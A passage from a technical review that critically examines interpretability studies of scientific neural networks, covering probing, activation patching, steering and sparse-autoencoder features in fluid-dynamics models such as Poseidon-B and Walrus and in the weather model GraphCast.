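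A related problem occurs in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when an attention layer is removed, another layer increases its effect and partly makes up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation is noisy and that some of it comes from the step that rescales activations. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it comes from components that already oppose an important signal in the intact model, rather than from a reaction to the removal. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposition. They showed this by changing the signal in graded amounts instead of swapping it once. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In a simulator, a small net effect could therefore hide a large effect and a similarly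 large opposing one.

For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with other interventions, such as deleting the component. In the pendulum network, the angle and angular velocity determine the energy, so removing everything from which even a nonlinear probe can recover energy would also remove information that any next-state predictor needs. Predictions would then get worse whether or not the network uses the energy.

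### Kinetic energy in Poseidon-B

Liao and Cao repeated the test on Poseidon-B, a much larger network that they hadn't trained themselves. It is the 158-million-parameter version of Poseidon (Herde, Raonić and colleagues, 2024), a foundation model for fluid dynamics and other systems governed by partial differential equations. The network divides a field of 128 by 128 pixels into small patches, merges these into coarser and coarser grids, and then expands them to produce the prediction. The coarsest stage is called the bottleneck.

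On 512 pairs of simulated flows, a linear probe at the bottleneck recovers the total kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92. Patching that direction gives τ = +0.06 for the model's own prediction and +0.85 for a head trained on the same frozen activations. The flows are numerical solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, although the paper calls them "real" trajectories, and they belong to one of the data sets on which Herde's team pretrained the model. Their kinetic energy is only approximately conserved, because viscosity gradually removes it.

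A further experiment, on artificial velocity fields, compared kinetic energy with total horizontal velocity at the bottleneck and at a layer close to the output. Total horizontal velocity is linear in the output.

| Layer | Quantity | Probe R² | Slope | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | kinetic energy | 0.85 | +0.0032 | +0.06 |
| Bottleneck | total horizontal velocity | 0.998 | −0.0007 | +0.06 |
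| Near the output | kinetic energy | 0.94 | +0.0002 | −0.04 |
| Near the output | total horizontal velocity | 1.00 | +0.1582 | +0.36 |

Liao and Cao interpret this as their algebraic rule appearing deep in the network, with the linear quantity becoming entangled only near the output. In two of the rows, however, the slope and the correlation have opposite signs, which is impossible if both come from the same pairs. The values are tiny, so the mismatch may only be noise between runs, but it is another reason not to interpret them closely.

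The test can miss information that the model uses, as the result for horizontal velocity at the bottleneck shows. In a flow with periodic boundaries and no outside force, the total horizontal velocity stays constant, so an accurate prediction has to reproduce the total from the input, and that information must reach the output somehow. Yet patching the total at the bottleneck has no effect, even though the probe reads it there almost perfectly.

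The intervention may have little effect because information can get around the bottleneck. Herde and colleagues describe additional layers that connect each stage on the way down with the stage of the same resolution on the way up. Liao and Cao instead attribute the lack of effect to the many nonlinear layers between the bottleneck and the output. Patching the connecting layers as well as the bottleneck would help to decide between the two explanations. Until someone does this, τ = +0.06 for kinetic energy shows only that one direction at one stage has little systematic effect, not that Poseidon-B ignores kinetic energy.

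### Predicting failure on new data

The transfer correlation would be useful, whatever its theoretical problems, if it predicted which simulators would fail on unfamiliar data. Liao and Cao tested twelve models on a task that a model could solve either with a conserved quantity or with a shortcut that stops working out of distribution. The probe's R² was 1.00 for every model. Across the twelve models, the *deployment gap*, which is τ for the head minus τ for the next-state prediction, had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy out of distribution.

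The models fall into two clusters. Six have a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14, and the other six have a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Two tight clusters always produce a correlation close to 1 or −1, so the correlation of 0.97 adds almost nothing to the observation that the groups differ. Any other measurement that differed between the groups would have correlated with accuracy about as strongly. The paper doesn't say what the task was or how six of the models came to rely on the shortcut. If the researchers trained them that way on purpose, the experiment is a single comparison between two training methods. A more convincing test would use models with a range of accuracies and check whether those with larger gaps are more accurate.

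The meaning of the gap also seems to change partway through the paper. By definition, a network that uses a quantity in its next-state prediction has a high second term and therefore a small gap. The paper advises other researchers to read a large gap as a sign that a quantity is represented but not used. In the shortcut experiment, though, the paper describes the models with the large gap as using the quantity, which is inconsistent with that definition.

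### Readable and used quantities in other networks

The general warning about probes has support beyond this preprint. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studies a transformer that extracts a chosen digit from a number written in a given base. Probes can read the intermediate values of the textbook method at one position in the network, but interventions show that the output doesn't use these values from that position. The paper doesn't rule out that the model uses the textbook method through routes it didn't test.

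*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranks them by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the output is to them. Removing features that rank highly on both lists changes the model's output much more than removing the same number that rank highly only by probe weight. This design is stronger than one that yields only a single near-zero score, because the same intervention changes the output clearly for some features and little for others.

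By contrast, *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that a probe's direction for a physical quantity does affect the output of three networks that generate video. The researchers took clips in which a ball rolls left and pushed the activations along the probe's direction for rightward motion. In all three networks, this reversed the ball more often than asking for rightward motion in the text prompt, which worked in 30 per cent of cases for one network and in 4 per cent or fewer for the others. As a control, they pushed the activations towards leftward motion, which never reversed the ball. Unlike the ball's energy, its direction of motion is visible in the frames that the network has to produce.

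## Steering and sparse features in a model of fluids

Walrus is a foundation model for fluids and related systems, with 1.3 billion parameters, about eight times as many as Poseidon-B. Two groups have studied it with tools from language models. Fear and colleagues found that adding a single direction to its activations can create vortices, remove them or speed up a simulation, and they take this as early evidence that Walrus has learned general physical concepts. But when Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for such concepts with a sparse autoencoder, they found patterns that appear and disappear without matching familiar physical quantities.

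These results don't contradict each other, since the two groups examined different layers in different ways. But the steering experiments show less about the inside of Walrus than they seem to, and the sparse-autoencoder study ranks features in a way that probably favours those that simply fade with time.

### Walrus and the shear flow

Polymathic AI, a research collaboration, trained Walrus on nineteen kinds of simulation, including those of plasmas, sound waves and ordinary fluids. An encoder turns several recent states into tokens, 40 transformer blocks process the tokens, and a decoder turns the result into a prediction of the change from the latest state to the next. In each block, one attention layer passes information between places and another passes it from earlier times to later ones.

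Both studies concentrate on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. The boundary between two layers is unstable, so a small ripple can roll up into a row of vortices. The simulations solve these equations:

∂u/∂t + u·∇u = −∇p + ν∇²u, with ∇·u = 0

∂s/∂t + u·∇s = D∇²s

Here u is the velocity, p is the pressure and s is the concentration of a tracer, such as a dye, that the flow carries. The viscosity ν is 1/Re, where Re is the Reynolds number, and the tracer's diffusivity D is ν/Sc, where Sc is the Schmidt number. Changing D changes how fast the tracer spreads but can't affect the velocity or the pressure, because s doesn't appear in the first line.

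### Adding and removing vortices

Fear and colleagues recorded activations at the last of the 40 blocks, just before the decoder. They ran Walrus on shear flows with vortices, covering 18 combinations of Reynolds and Schmidt number, and on laminar flows (smooth, parallel layers), covering 10 combinations. For each position i in the grid of tokens, meaning one place at one time, they computed

Δᵢ = (mean of aᵢ over vortex flows − mean of aᵢ over laminar flows) / σᵢ

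where aᵢ is the activation at that position and σᵢ is its standard deviation across the data. During a rollout they then changed the activations at every position and time step to

a′ = a + α‖a‖² Δ/‖Δ‖²

and rescaled the result to the original length of a. Without the squares, α would be the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's own length. As printed, the added vector also gets shorter as Δ gets longer, so the same α can mean a strong push for one direction and a weak one for another.

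Subtracting the vortex direction from a flow with two large vortices progressively flattened the flow into parallel layers as the strength increased from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0. Adding the direction to a laminar flow produced slight rotation starting at a strength of 0.1 and well-formed vortices at 0.4 to 0.5.

The two results are more convincing together than separately. Walrus predicts changes, so an edit that merely shrank every predicted change would leave the flow in its initial smooth layers and look like suppression, as the researchers point out. But such an edit couldn't create a vortex. Creating one may be easy, since many kinds of disturbance can set off an unstable flow, but a general disturbance is unlikely to remove vortices that already exist. The paper doesn't compare the vortex direction with random directions of the same length, a comparison that would show how easy it is to create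 a vortex by accident.

The direction may also encode some differences in the flows' starting conditions as well as vorticity, a confound like the one in the cart example, where the fast carts were further along the track. All four Reynolds numbers in the data appear in both the vortex and laminar groups, and the Schmidt number can't affect the motion. Something else must therefore separate the groups, presumably the starting conditions, such as the number and width of the layers.

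The researchers derived two more directions in the same way. For diffusion, they subtracted activations for a flow with low tracer diffusivity from those for a flow with the same viscosity and 50 times the diffusivity. Adding this direction at a strength of 0.1 blurred the boundaries in the tracer, and subtracting it sharpened them. The test flow had the same parameters as the high-diffusivity flow used to find the direction, so this is weak evidence that the direction works on other flows.

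The direction for speed came from simulations that differed only in the time between frames. Adding it made a vortex form earlier in the rollout, and subtracting it delayed the vortex. This could happen without an internal representation of time, because in a network that predicts changes, an edit that makes each change a little larger would have much the same effect.

### Moving the directions to other systems

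The most surprising results come from applying these directions to simulations of other systems, at strengths of +0.1 and −0.1. Grid sizes differ between systems, so Fear and colleagues mostly averaged Δ over all positions to get a single vector that they could add at every position.

In a fluid heated from below and cooled from above, adding the averaged vortex direction made convection start earlier and grow larger, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In a compressible gas without viscosity, adding it produced more and larger vortices, especially along shock fronts, where they would be expected. The speed direction made the shock fronts move faster or slower. In the Gray–Scott system, where two chemicals react and diffuse but nothing flows, the vortex direction turned moving spots called gliders into spirals.

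They suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation that isn't tied to any one system. That could be right, and the averaged direction is the best evidence for it, because it contains no information about where the vortices were. But the spirals in the chemical system may have a simpler explanation. The Gray–Scott simulations in the training collection include spirals as well as gliders, so the edit may have pushed Walrus from one pattern in its training data to another. If random directions also produced spirals, the spirals would not be evidence that Walrus represents rotation abstractly.

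When the researchers kept the position information, the results were stranger. In the heated fluid, adding and subtracting the vortex direction both increased convection, and the zones of high and low pressure changed places. In laminar shear flow, subtracting the direction also inverted the pressure field instead of flattening it. The researchers note that these results don't fit the idea that adding the direction raises vorticity and subtracting it lowers vorticity.

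It does fit the physics of instability. A ripple in a shear layer grows into vortices, and so does the same ripple turned upside down, but its vortices form half a wavelength further along. Similarly, inverting a disturbance in convection swaps the rising and sinking regions. The full Δ contains something like an average picture of where vortices form, so adding or subtracting it may introduce a ripple of one sign or the other. If so, the direction works partly as a disturbance with a particular shape, which then grows through Walrus's ordinary predictions.

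### Whether the steered flows obey the equations

Fear and colleagues judged success by looking at images of selected frames. They report that steering changes all the fields "in a physically self-consistent manner", but they also call the physicality of the results a key open problem. When the starting flow was far from forming vortices, forcing one required a high steering strength, at which the vertical velocity and pressure were completely distorted.

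Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared single steps of the unsteered Walrus model with the reference simulation and couldn't see the errors by eye. The energy spectrum, which measures how much energy the flow has at each spatial scale, showed that Walrus systematically predicts too little energy at intermediate scales and too much at small ones. A steered flow could therefore also look convincing while violating the equations.

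The result of the diffusion experiment doesn't match what the equations predict for a change in D alone. Fear and colleagues observed that adding the diffusion direction also spread out the low-pressure zones and smoothed the velocity, and they list the smoother gradients among their encouraging signs. But the flows they used to find the direction had the same viscosity and differed only in D, which can't affect velocity or pressure. Raising D alone would have blurred the dye and left velocity and pressure unchanged. The steered flow looks more like one with a higher viscosity, or like a general blur.

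Measurements on the existing rollouts could settle some of these questions. It is easy to compute how much the steered and unsteered predictions violate ∇·u = 0, the condition that fluid doesn't pile up anywhere. One could also estimate ν and D from the predicted fields. If steering produces a modified but consistent physics, a single new value of D should fit the whole steered flow, with ν unchanged. For the speed direction, each steered frame should match a slightly later frame of the unsteered rollout. In the compressible gas, the speed direction also created swirls along a shock front, and this comparison would show whether they would have appeared later without steering.

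### What an edit at the last block can show

These experiments alter the activation after the last of the 40 blocks, which limits what they can show about the network. Within that step, the altered activation goes straight to the decoder, so the immediate effect is close to adding a pattern to the output. Vorticity is visible in the velocity field that Walrus has to produce, so some direction near the output is bound to affect it. The result therefore shows that the decoder responds to the direction, but not that the earlier blocks compute with it.

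The rest of the network becomes involved at the next step, when the steered output is fed back in as input. Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus then simulates the natural growth of a valid disturbance, follows modified physics, or merely has its output edited at every step. They injected the direction at every step, so their experiments don't distinguish these cases.

One useful test would be to stop the injection after a few steps. If the vortex kept growing, that growth would come from Walrus's ordinary predictions. Another test would be to measure how the injection changes the first predicted state, add that change directly to the state, and run Walrus without steering. If the same vortex appeared, the injection would be equivalent to a small change in the fluid itself. Steering would then be useful for exploring simulations but would provide little evidence about concepts inside the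 model. That evidence would have to come from injections at earlier blocks, which the researchers leave for future work.

### Ranking features by enstrophy

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald did look at an earlier point, block 20. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its spatial attention layer and had to find anything of interest among 22,528 features. To narrow the search they used enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of swirling:

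ℰ = ∫ω² dA, where ω = ∂u_y/∂x − ∂u_x/∂y

The vorticity ω measures how fast the fluid rotates at each point, and the integral covers the whole area. For one reference simulation, they summed each feature's activity over all 1,024 token positions at each time step, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between this total and the enstrophy. This correlation compares only the order of the values, and it equals 1 if both series have the same ordering across time steps.

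The best feature scored 0.85. To find what chance could produce, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values in time 100 times and recomputed the correlations, which gave a threshold of 0.30. About 10 per cent of the features, or some 2,250, exceed it according to the text, but a figure caption gives 6 per cent. Either way, they conclude that enstrophy doesn't identify the features that matter.

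At step 15, the leading features are active in the same kinds of region in two simulations with different Reynolds and Schmidt numbers. For example, one feature is active in layers with a high tracer concentration and another in layers with a low concentration. By later steps this agreement has mostly disappeared, and similar-looking vortices don't reliably activate the same features. A third simulation shows hardly any pattern. The researchers can't say whether this inconsistency comes from Walrus, the autoencoder or their way of ranking features.

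### Why shuffling sets the threshold too low

The ranking is a likely cause. Enstrophy changes smoothly, so its values at consecutive steps are close. Shuffling removes this smoothness, so the threshold is set for a series whose steps are independent of one another. Two smooth series can easily match by chance, because each may mostly drift up or down over the run.

The reported significance of the best feature corresponds to about 110 independent time steps, for which chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the smoothness leaves only about 10 independent observations, the standard deviation rises to 0.33, so a correlation of 0.30 is unremarkable, and the 1 per cent threshold rises to about 0.75. Even a correlation of 0.85 would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries, or about twenty times among 22,528 features if all of them were active and varied independently.

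For this particular flow, the problem is worse. In a two-dimensional flow with periodic edges and no outside force, the equations imply

dℰ/dt = −2ν ∫|∇ω|² dA

The right-hand side is never positive, so total enstrophy can only fall. Ranking the time steps from lowest to highest enstrophy therefore puts them in reverse order, and a feature's rank correlation with enstrophy is minus its rank correlation with time. Any feature whose total activity steadily declines would score close to 1, whether it responds to swirling, to the mixing of the dye or to nothing physical.

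This may also explain part of the study's main finding. A ranking that rewards declining activity selects features that are most active early on, so we would expect their patterns to fade. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest that Walrus may smooth the flow too much, leaving less structure for later steps. But they always gave it inputs from the reference simulation and had it predict only one step ahead, so its smoothing couldn't build up over successive steps.

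Two other details support this. When the researchers repeated the ranking, apparently with the rate of change of enstrophy, the best score was only 0.50, against a threshold of 0.48. Several of the leading features are also active inside the layers or between the regions of high enstrophy, whereas a feature that measured local swirling should be active in the high-enstrophy regions themselves.

A better test would hold time fixed. The researchers already have enstrophy on the same 32 by 32 grid as the features, so they could check whether a feature is most active where the fluid swirls most at a given step. They could also compare many simulations at the same step to see whether the feature is more active in those with more enstrophy. Neighbouring places resemble each other too, so the chance threshold would still have to account for that. The researchers also didn't switch any feature off,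 so even a perfect match wouldn't show whether Walrus uses the feature.

### Shifting the timing of a wake

Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, edited the features of MeshGraphNet, a graph network that predicts a fluid's velocity at the points of an irregular mesh. Fluid flowing past a cylinder sheds vortices at regular intervals. A learned simulator may reproduce the vortices accurately but gradually drift out of phase with the real flow, and the researchers wanted to correct this without retraining.

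They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the network's activations, which have 128 numbers per mesh point. They then looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the shedding frequency a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. Rotating such a pair by an angle φ changes

(cos θ, sin θ) into (cos(θ + φ), sin(θ + φ))

which moves the oscillation forward in time and leaves its size alone. In practice, they reduced each feature's activity over the mesh to eight spatial patterns, rotated the strengths of those patterns, and fitted an angle that varies slowly over 121 frames. The target was the network's own prediction shifted by 8 frames, about a third of a cycle. They repeated the procedure on the raw activations and on their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

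| Edit | Share of the squared error removed |
|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of sparse-autoencoder features | 26.1% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw activation numbers | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to features | 0.0% |
| Multiplying features by a constant | −118.6% |
| Fixing features at a constant | −494.1% |

The sparse features worked better in every setting tested. The researchers attribute this to sparsity, since a feature active only in the wake can be rotated without disturbing the rest of the flow. But the autoencoder also offers eight times as many features from which to choose good pairs, which could explain the result too, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

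The failure of the three simpler edits is less informative. Multiplying an oscillation by a constant changes its size, adding a constant changes its centre, and holding it at a fixed value stops it, so none of these edits is suited to changing its timing. The score of −118.6 per cent for multiplication also suggests that the optimisation failed. The researchers say they optimised the multiplier, and a multiplier of 1 would have left the prediction unchanged and scored zero.

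Even the best correction is modest, leaving an error 0.99 times the typical size of the target velocities, about the same as predicting zero everywhere. The error without steering is about 1.15, so rotating principal components also brings the prediction closer to the target, with an error of 1.06, even though this is above the threshold of 1 that Hu and colleagues use to identify an improvement over no steering. They tested one flow and one time shift, and they chose the settings on the same trajectory they used for the final scores, which they acknowledge.

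As in the Walrus experiments, the researchers made the edit just before the decoder. They also fitted the rotation directly to the desired output. Their result shows that sparse features can be a convenient way to correct a prediction, but it doesn't show how MeshGraphNet tracks the cycle.

### Features that are functions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single number per activation. If the activation describes a whole field, that number can express how strongly a pattern is present but not where it is. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, replace the number with a map. Their method borrows from neural operators, which are networks that take in one function and return another, and which can therefore work on grids of different resolutions. It rebuilds the input x as

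x ≈ D₁ ∗ z₁ + D₂ ∗ z₂ + … + Dₙ ∗ zₙ

where each D is a learned pattern, each z is a map of where and how strongly the pattern appears, and ∗ (convolution) places a copy of the pattern wherever the map is active. The method keeps only a few patterns for each input and only a few active places for each pattern.

When a handwritten digit slides across the frame in one demonstration, the new autoencoder uses the same patterns throughout and moves their maps, while an ordinary one keeps switching features. The new autoencoder also works at higher resolutions than those it was trained on. Both properties would be useful for drifting vortices and storms, but Tolooshams and colleagues demonstrate them on image datasets, not on the activations of a physics model. The advantage may also be smaller for a model like Walrus. An ordinary autoencoder applied to each token separately already gives a map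 of each feature, and a vortex that moves to another token can in principle activate the same feature there.

### Sparse autoencoders on physics-informed networks

Unlike a learned simulator, a physics-informed network takes a position x and a time t and returns the solution u(x, t) of one particular equation, and its training penalises it for violating that equation. The network in *PhysSAE* has five layers of 128 neurons, and the autoencoder has 512 features. The study covers six cases, including heat flow, a shock wave and waves carried along at constant speed. It reports that features correlate with physical quantities, at up to 0.95, and that removing a feature changes the solution only in a limited region.

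The highest correlation is between x − 30t and a feature from a network whose solution has an error of 95 per cent. The equation describes a wave moving at speed 30, so the true solution depends on x − 30t. The paper takes the correlation as a sign that the network has learned the equation's central invariant despite failing to solve the equation. But 30t varies far more than x. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, x − 30t has a correlation of −0.998 with t. A feature that tracked only t, one of the network's two inputs, would therefore match x − 30t almost as well.

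The removal experiments add less than they appear to, because the network's last layer is linear. If feature k has activity z_k and direction d_k, removing it changes the solution by

Δu = z_k(x, t) × (w · d_k)

where w contains the output weights. The part in brackets is the same everywhere. For a solution with a single output, the map of the effect is therefore just the map of the feature's activity multiplied by a constant, and it can't provide separate evidence about what the feature does.

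The published results also contradict two of the paper's claims. In the results table, the features of a simpler method, a sparse linear dictionary, have more concentrated effects than the autoencoder's features in three of the six cases. The text says that the autoencoder's features have the most concentrated effects in all six. The paper also compares the features that best match a physical quantity with randomly chosen features of similar activity. The score for this comparison is positive in four of the six cases, which the paper describes as a success, but by its own definition a positive score means that the random features have the more concentrated effects.

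Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start gave largely different features. When the two sets were matched as closely as possible, the paired features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.35, where 1 means identical directions, and only 1 to 2 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.7.

### Steering a model of video

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) applies steering to VideoMAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. A linear probe on the sixth of its twelve layers (layer 5, counting from 0) distinguishes physically possible from impossible scenes with 70 per cent accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raises its estimate that a scene is impossible to 100 per cent, and subtracting it lowers the estimate to zero. Such a shift is close to guaranteed, since the same probe measures the result.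 The paper also finds that edits to later layers have no effect, but this can't show where VideoMAE represents physics, because those edits come after the layer the probe measures.

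## Storms and other features inside a weather model

Sparse autoencoders have given some of their clearest results in weather models. In GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, one feature tracks tropical cyclones around the globe, and turning it up or down makes the forecast storm stronger or weaker. The Walrus autoencoder produced no feature as recognisable. Most of the matches between GraphCast's features and the weather, however, could come straight from the model's inputs, which include pressure, wind, the season and the time of day. The better evidence comes from editing the network, and from signs that its later layers encode where a storm will be.

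### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) takes two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It makes a ten-day forecast by repeating this step 40 times, using its own predictions as input. Each state has 227 numbers, such as temperature, wind and humidity at 37 pressure levels, for each of about a million points on a latitude–longitude grid. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

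An encoder condenses the grid onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes, roughly 110 kilometres apart. The mesh comes from repeatedly dividing the triangles of a 20-sided solid, and it keeps the edges from every stage. A few nodes therefore have very long links as well as short ones, which lets information cross the globe quickly. The nodes exchange messages in 16 layers, and after each layer every node has an activation of 512 numbers. A decoder turns the final activations into a predicted change in the weather.

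The training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model.

### Weather patterns in the dictionary

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, recorded GraphCast's activations after the eighth layer for 40 years of six-hourly weather, which gave 2.39 billion vectors. They trained several top-k autoencoders on these vectors. The one they discuss most has 4,096 features, of which 32 are active at any node. It processes each node separately, without the node's location or the date.

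Many of the features rise and fall once a day or once a year. One is active over deserts in the early morning, another over rainforests during the day, and a third along the belt of heavy rain near the equator. An autoencoder fitted to an untrained GraphCast also has features with such cycles, so the cycles alone aren't evidence of learning.

Two seasonal features follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette find this notable because sea ice is not among GraphCast's variables. They suggest that the model infers it, but add that they have shown only a correlation. The inference may be easy, because GraphCast receives the air temperature two metres above the surface, and in winter the air over ice is usually much colder than the air over open water. GraphCast also receives a map of land and sea, the location and the time of year, so a feature for "very cold air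 over the sea" or "polar ocean in winter" would produce much the same pattern. Comparing the same calendar date in different years would help, since the area where a purely seasonal feature is active wouldn't shrink in years with unusually little ice.

### Scoring the cyclone feature

For tropical cyclones, the researchers had a data set in which people had marked the outlines of storms on weather maps. They fitted a separate probe to each feature, predicting whether a node lies inside a storm, and scored it by F1:

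F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged nodes that are in a storm, and recall is the share of storm nodes that the probe flags. The best feature, 3243, scored 0.48 on storms from 2019 to 2021. The best single neuron scored 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette call essentially random.

The neuron may be better at detecting cyclones than its F1 of 0.01 suggests. There are about 10,000 nodes outside storms for every node inside one, so even a low false-alarm rate makes precision very low. A probe that caught 90 per cent of storm nodes and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would have a precision of 0.009 and an F1 of 0.02. Flagging every node would give an F1 of 0.0002. The probes' training also gave storm and non-storm nodes equal total weight, which encourages false alarms. This has little effect on a sparse feature, which is exactly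 zero at most nodes, but it matters more for a neuron, which is active everywhere. The gap between 0.48 and 0.01 therefore shows that the feature is much more selective, but the neurons may still contain information about cyclones.

The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. A single neuron scored 0.30, close to the scores of the autoencoders' features. The autoencoders found no good feature for blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system diverts the weather around it for days. The best F1 was 0.1. A pattern counts as blocking partly because it persists, and two states six hours apart contain little information about how long it has lasted.

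### Making Hurricane Ida stronger or weaker

MacMillan and Ouellette then edited feature 3243 during a forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021 as the storm began to intensify rapidly. If z is the feature's activity at a node and d its direction, the edit is

h_new = h + γzd

They tried values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5 and applied the edit at every step of a ten-day rollout. Because the edit is proportional to z, it changes nothing at nodes where the feature is inactive. Larger values of γ gave higher winds and lower central pressure, and smaller values did the opposite. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, except at γ = 0.5, where it grew without limit. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

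This is stronger evidence than the Walrus steering experiments provide, for two reasons. The edit comes halfway through the network, so eight more layers process it before the decoder does. The researchers also checked the results against physical laws instead of judging them only by eye. One of these laws relates the wind speed v around a storm to the slope of a pressure surface:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

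Here Z is the height of the surface, r is the distance from the storm's centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is a number that depends on latitude. At Ida's latitude, 100 kilometres from the centre, raising the wind from 30 to 36 metres per second requires a slope about 40 per cent steeper, so an edit that increased only the wind would break this relation. In the edited forecasts, the relation held well for moderate values of γ, and mass conservation and the vertical balance of forces also largely held.

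However, MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that GraphCast restores these balances after any disturbance, in which case they would be a property of the later layers and not of the feature.

### Controls in seven storms

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder to study one feature associated with convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and another associated with vorticity near the surface. Their edit changes only the part of a feature's activity z that exceeds its level on storm-free days:

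z_new = z + (α − 1) × max(z − z_normal, 0)

If a feature's normal level is 1 and its activity is 5, setting α to 0 returns the activity to 1 and setting α to 2 raises it to 9. The edit covered the area within 1,500 kilometres of seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. Setting α to 0 reduced the forecast fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. The same edit to control features that are active about as often worldwide reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa.

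The controls were almost certain to show little effect, because inside the storms they are only about 2 per cent as active as the convection features, which left almost nothing to remove. Even if they had the same effect per unit of activity, the expected change would be only about 0.05 hPa. Gu and Last also tried a fairer control, random directions with edits of the same size, but only for a group of convection features, and they didn't include it in their main comparison.

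GraphCast usually underestimates how fast such storms intensify, so the researchers also tested whether amplifying the features would correct the forecasts. With the best α for each storm, the convection feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51 per cent, but choosing α this way requires knowing the outcome. The table shows the results when α is chosen for each storm using only the other six.

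| Forecast | Median pressure error | Storms improved |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.4 hPa | |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa | 5 of 7 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 hPa | 7 of 7 |
| Average error of the other storms added to the forecast | 2.3 hPa | 6 of 7 |

The convection feature makes the median forecast worse. The vorticity feature improves every forecast, but simple arithmetic on the finished forecast helps about as much. Both are also judged against ERA5, whose coarse grid makes these storms more than 40 hPa too weak. The vorticity result is still useful evidence about GraphCast, because it shows that increasing one direction inside the network changes seven different storms in the expected way.

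### A feature tied to the mesh

Some features in GraphCast follow the mesh instead of the weather. Gu and Last identified them by rotating the atmosphere in longitude and checking which features stayed at the same nodes. Six consistently stayed. Setting one of them to zero increased the two-day forecast error in the height of the 500 hPa surface by 1.5 metres, or 19 per cent. Removing a feature that covers a similar area had almost no effect. Gu and Last conclude that a feature can matter to a forecast without having a physical meaning.

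That is probably true, but the experiment may only show that GraphCast depends on a constant that was present throughout training. If a feature has nearly the same activity whatever the weather, the later layers can use it as a constant, like the b in a probe. Deleting it then gives those layers inputs unlike any in training. Replacing the activity at each node with its long-term average would keep the constant but remove any information about the current weather. If the forecast stayed accurate, the feature would be part of how GraphCast computes the forecast, but it wouldn't carry information about the weather.

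### Position, intensity and pressure in 205 cyclones

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether cyclone features track a storm's position, intensity or shape, using 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They are a different group from the one that studied orbits, but their autoencoders are the same size as the one above. They took positions and sizes from an international archive of cyclone tracks. For intensity and shape, they used the difference between sea-level pressure and its normal value for that place, date and hour in ERA5.

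At the eighth layer, the best feature had a median F1 of 0.51 for position, and its activity had a median rank correlation of 0.64 with the pattern of low pressure. The next three features scored 0.20, 0.19 and 0.15 for position. The best feature's activity varied during a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian, the feature was weak at first, reached an F1 of 0.85 near the storm's peak and declined as the storm weakened.

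The researchers conclude that information about each attribute is distributed over several features. They measure this with an effective number of features,

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one feature's share of the total score. For the four position scores above, N is 3.1 out of a possible 4, even though the first feature scores two and a half times as much as the second. N is therefore a generous measure of how widely information is spread.

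Over the whole dictionary, N is 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. A feature can score well on intensity just by having a typical level of activity, whether or not that activity changes with the storm, so 703 is not a count of features that track storm strength. Suppose three storms have scaled intensities of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. A feature stuck at 0.25 is wrong by a median of 0.10, while one stuck at zero, the baseline in the study, is wrong by 0.25. The first feature would score 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.6 without tracking anything. Measuring the correlation between activity and intensity would avoid this problem.

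Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders from different random starts. The position score of the best feature ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and its lead over the second-best ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. The autoencoder they analyse in detail had the highest score. All five had some features that tracked both position and pressure pattern, but training may not produce a single dominant cyclone feature. The edits to Hurricane Ida and the seven later storms all used one autoencoder, so repeating them with others would show how much of the effect comes from GraphCast rather than the choice of autoencoder.

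Liu and colleagues made no edits to the network, and they say that their results show correspondence and not use.

### Seasons and storms in Aurora

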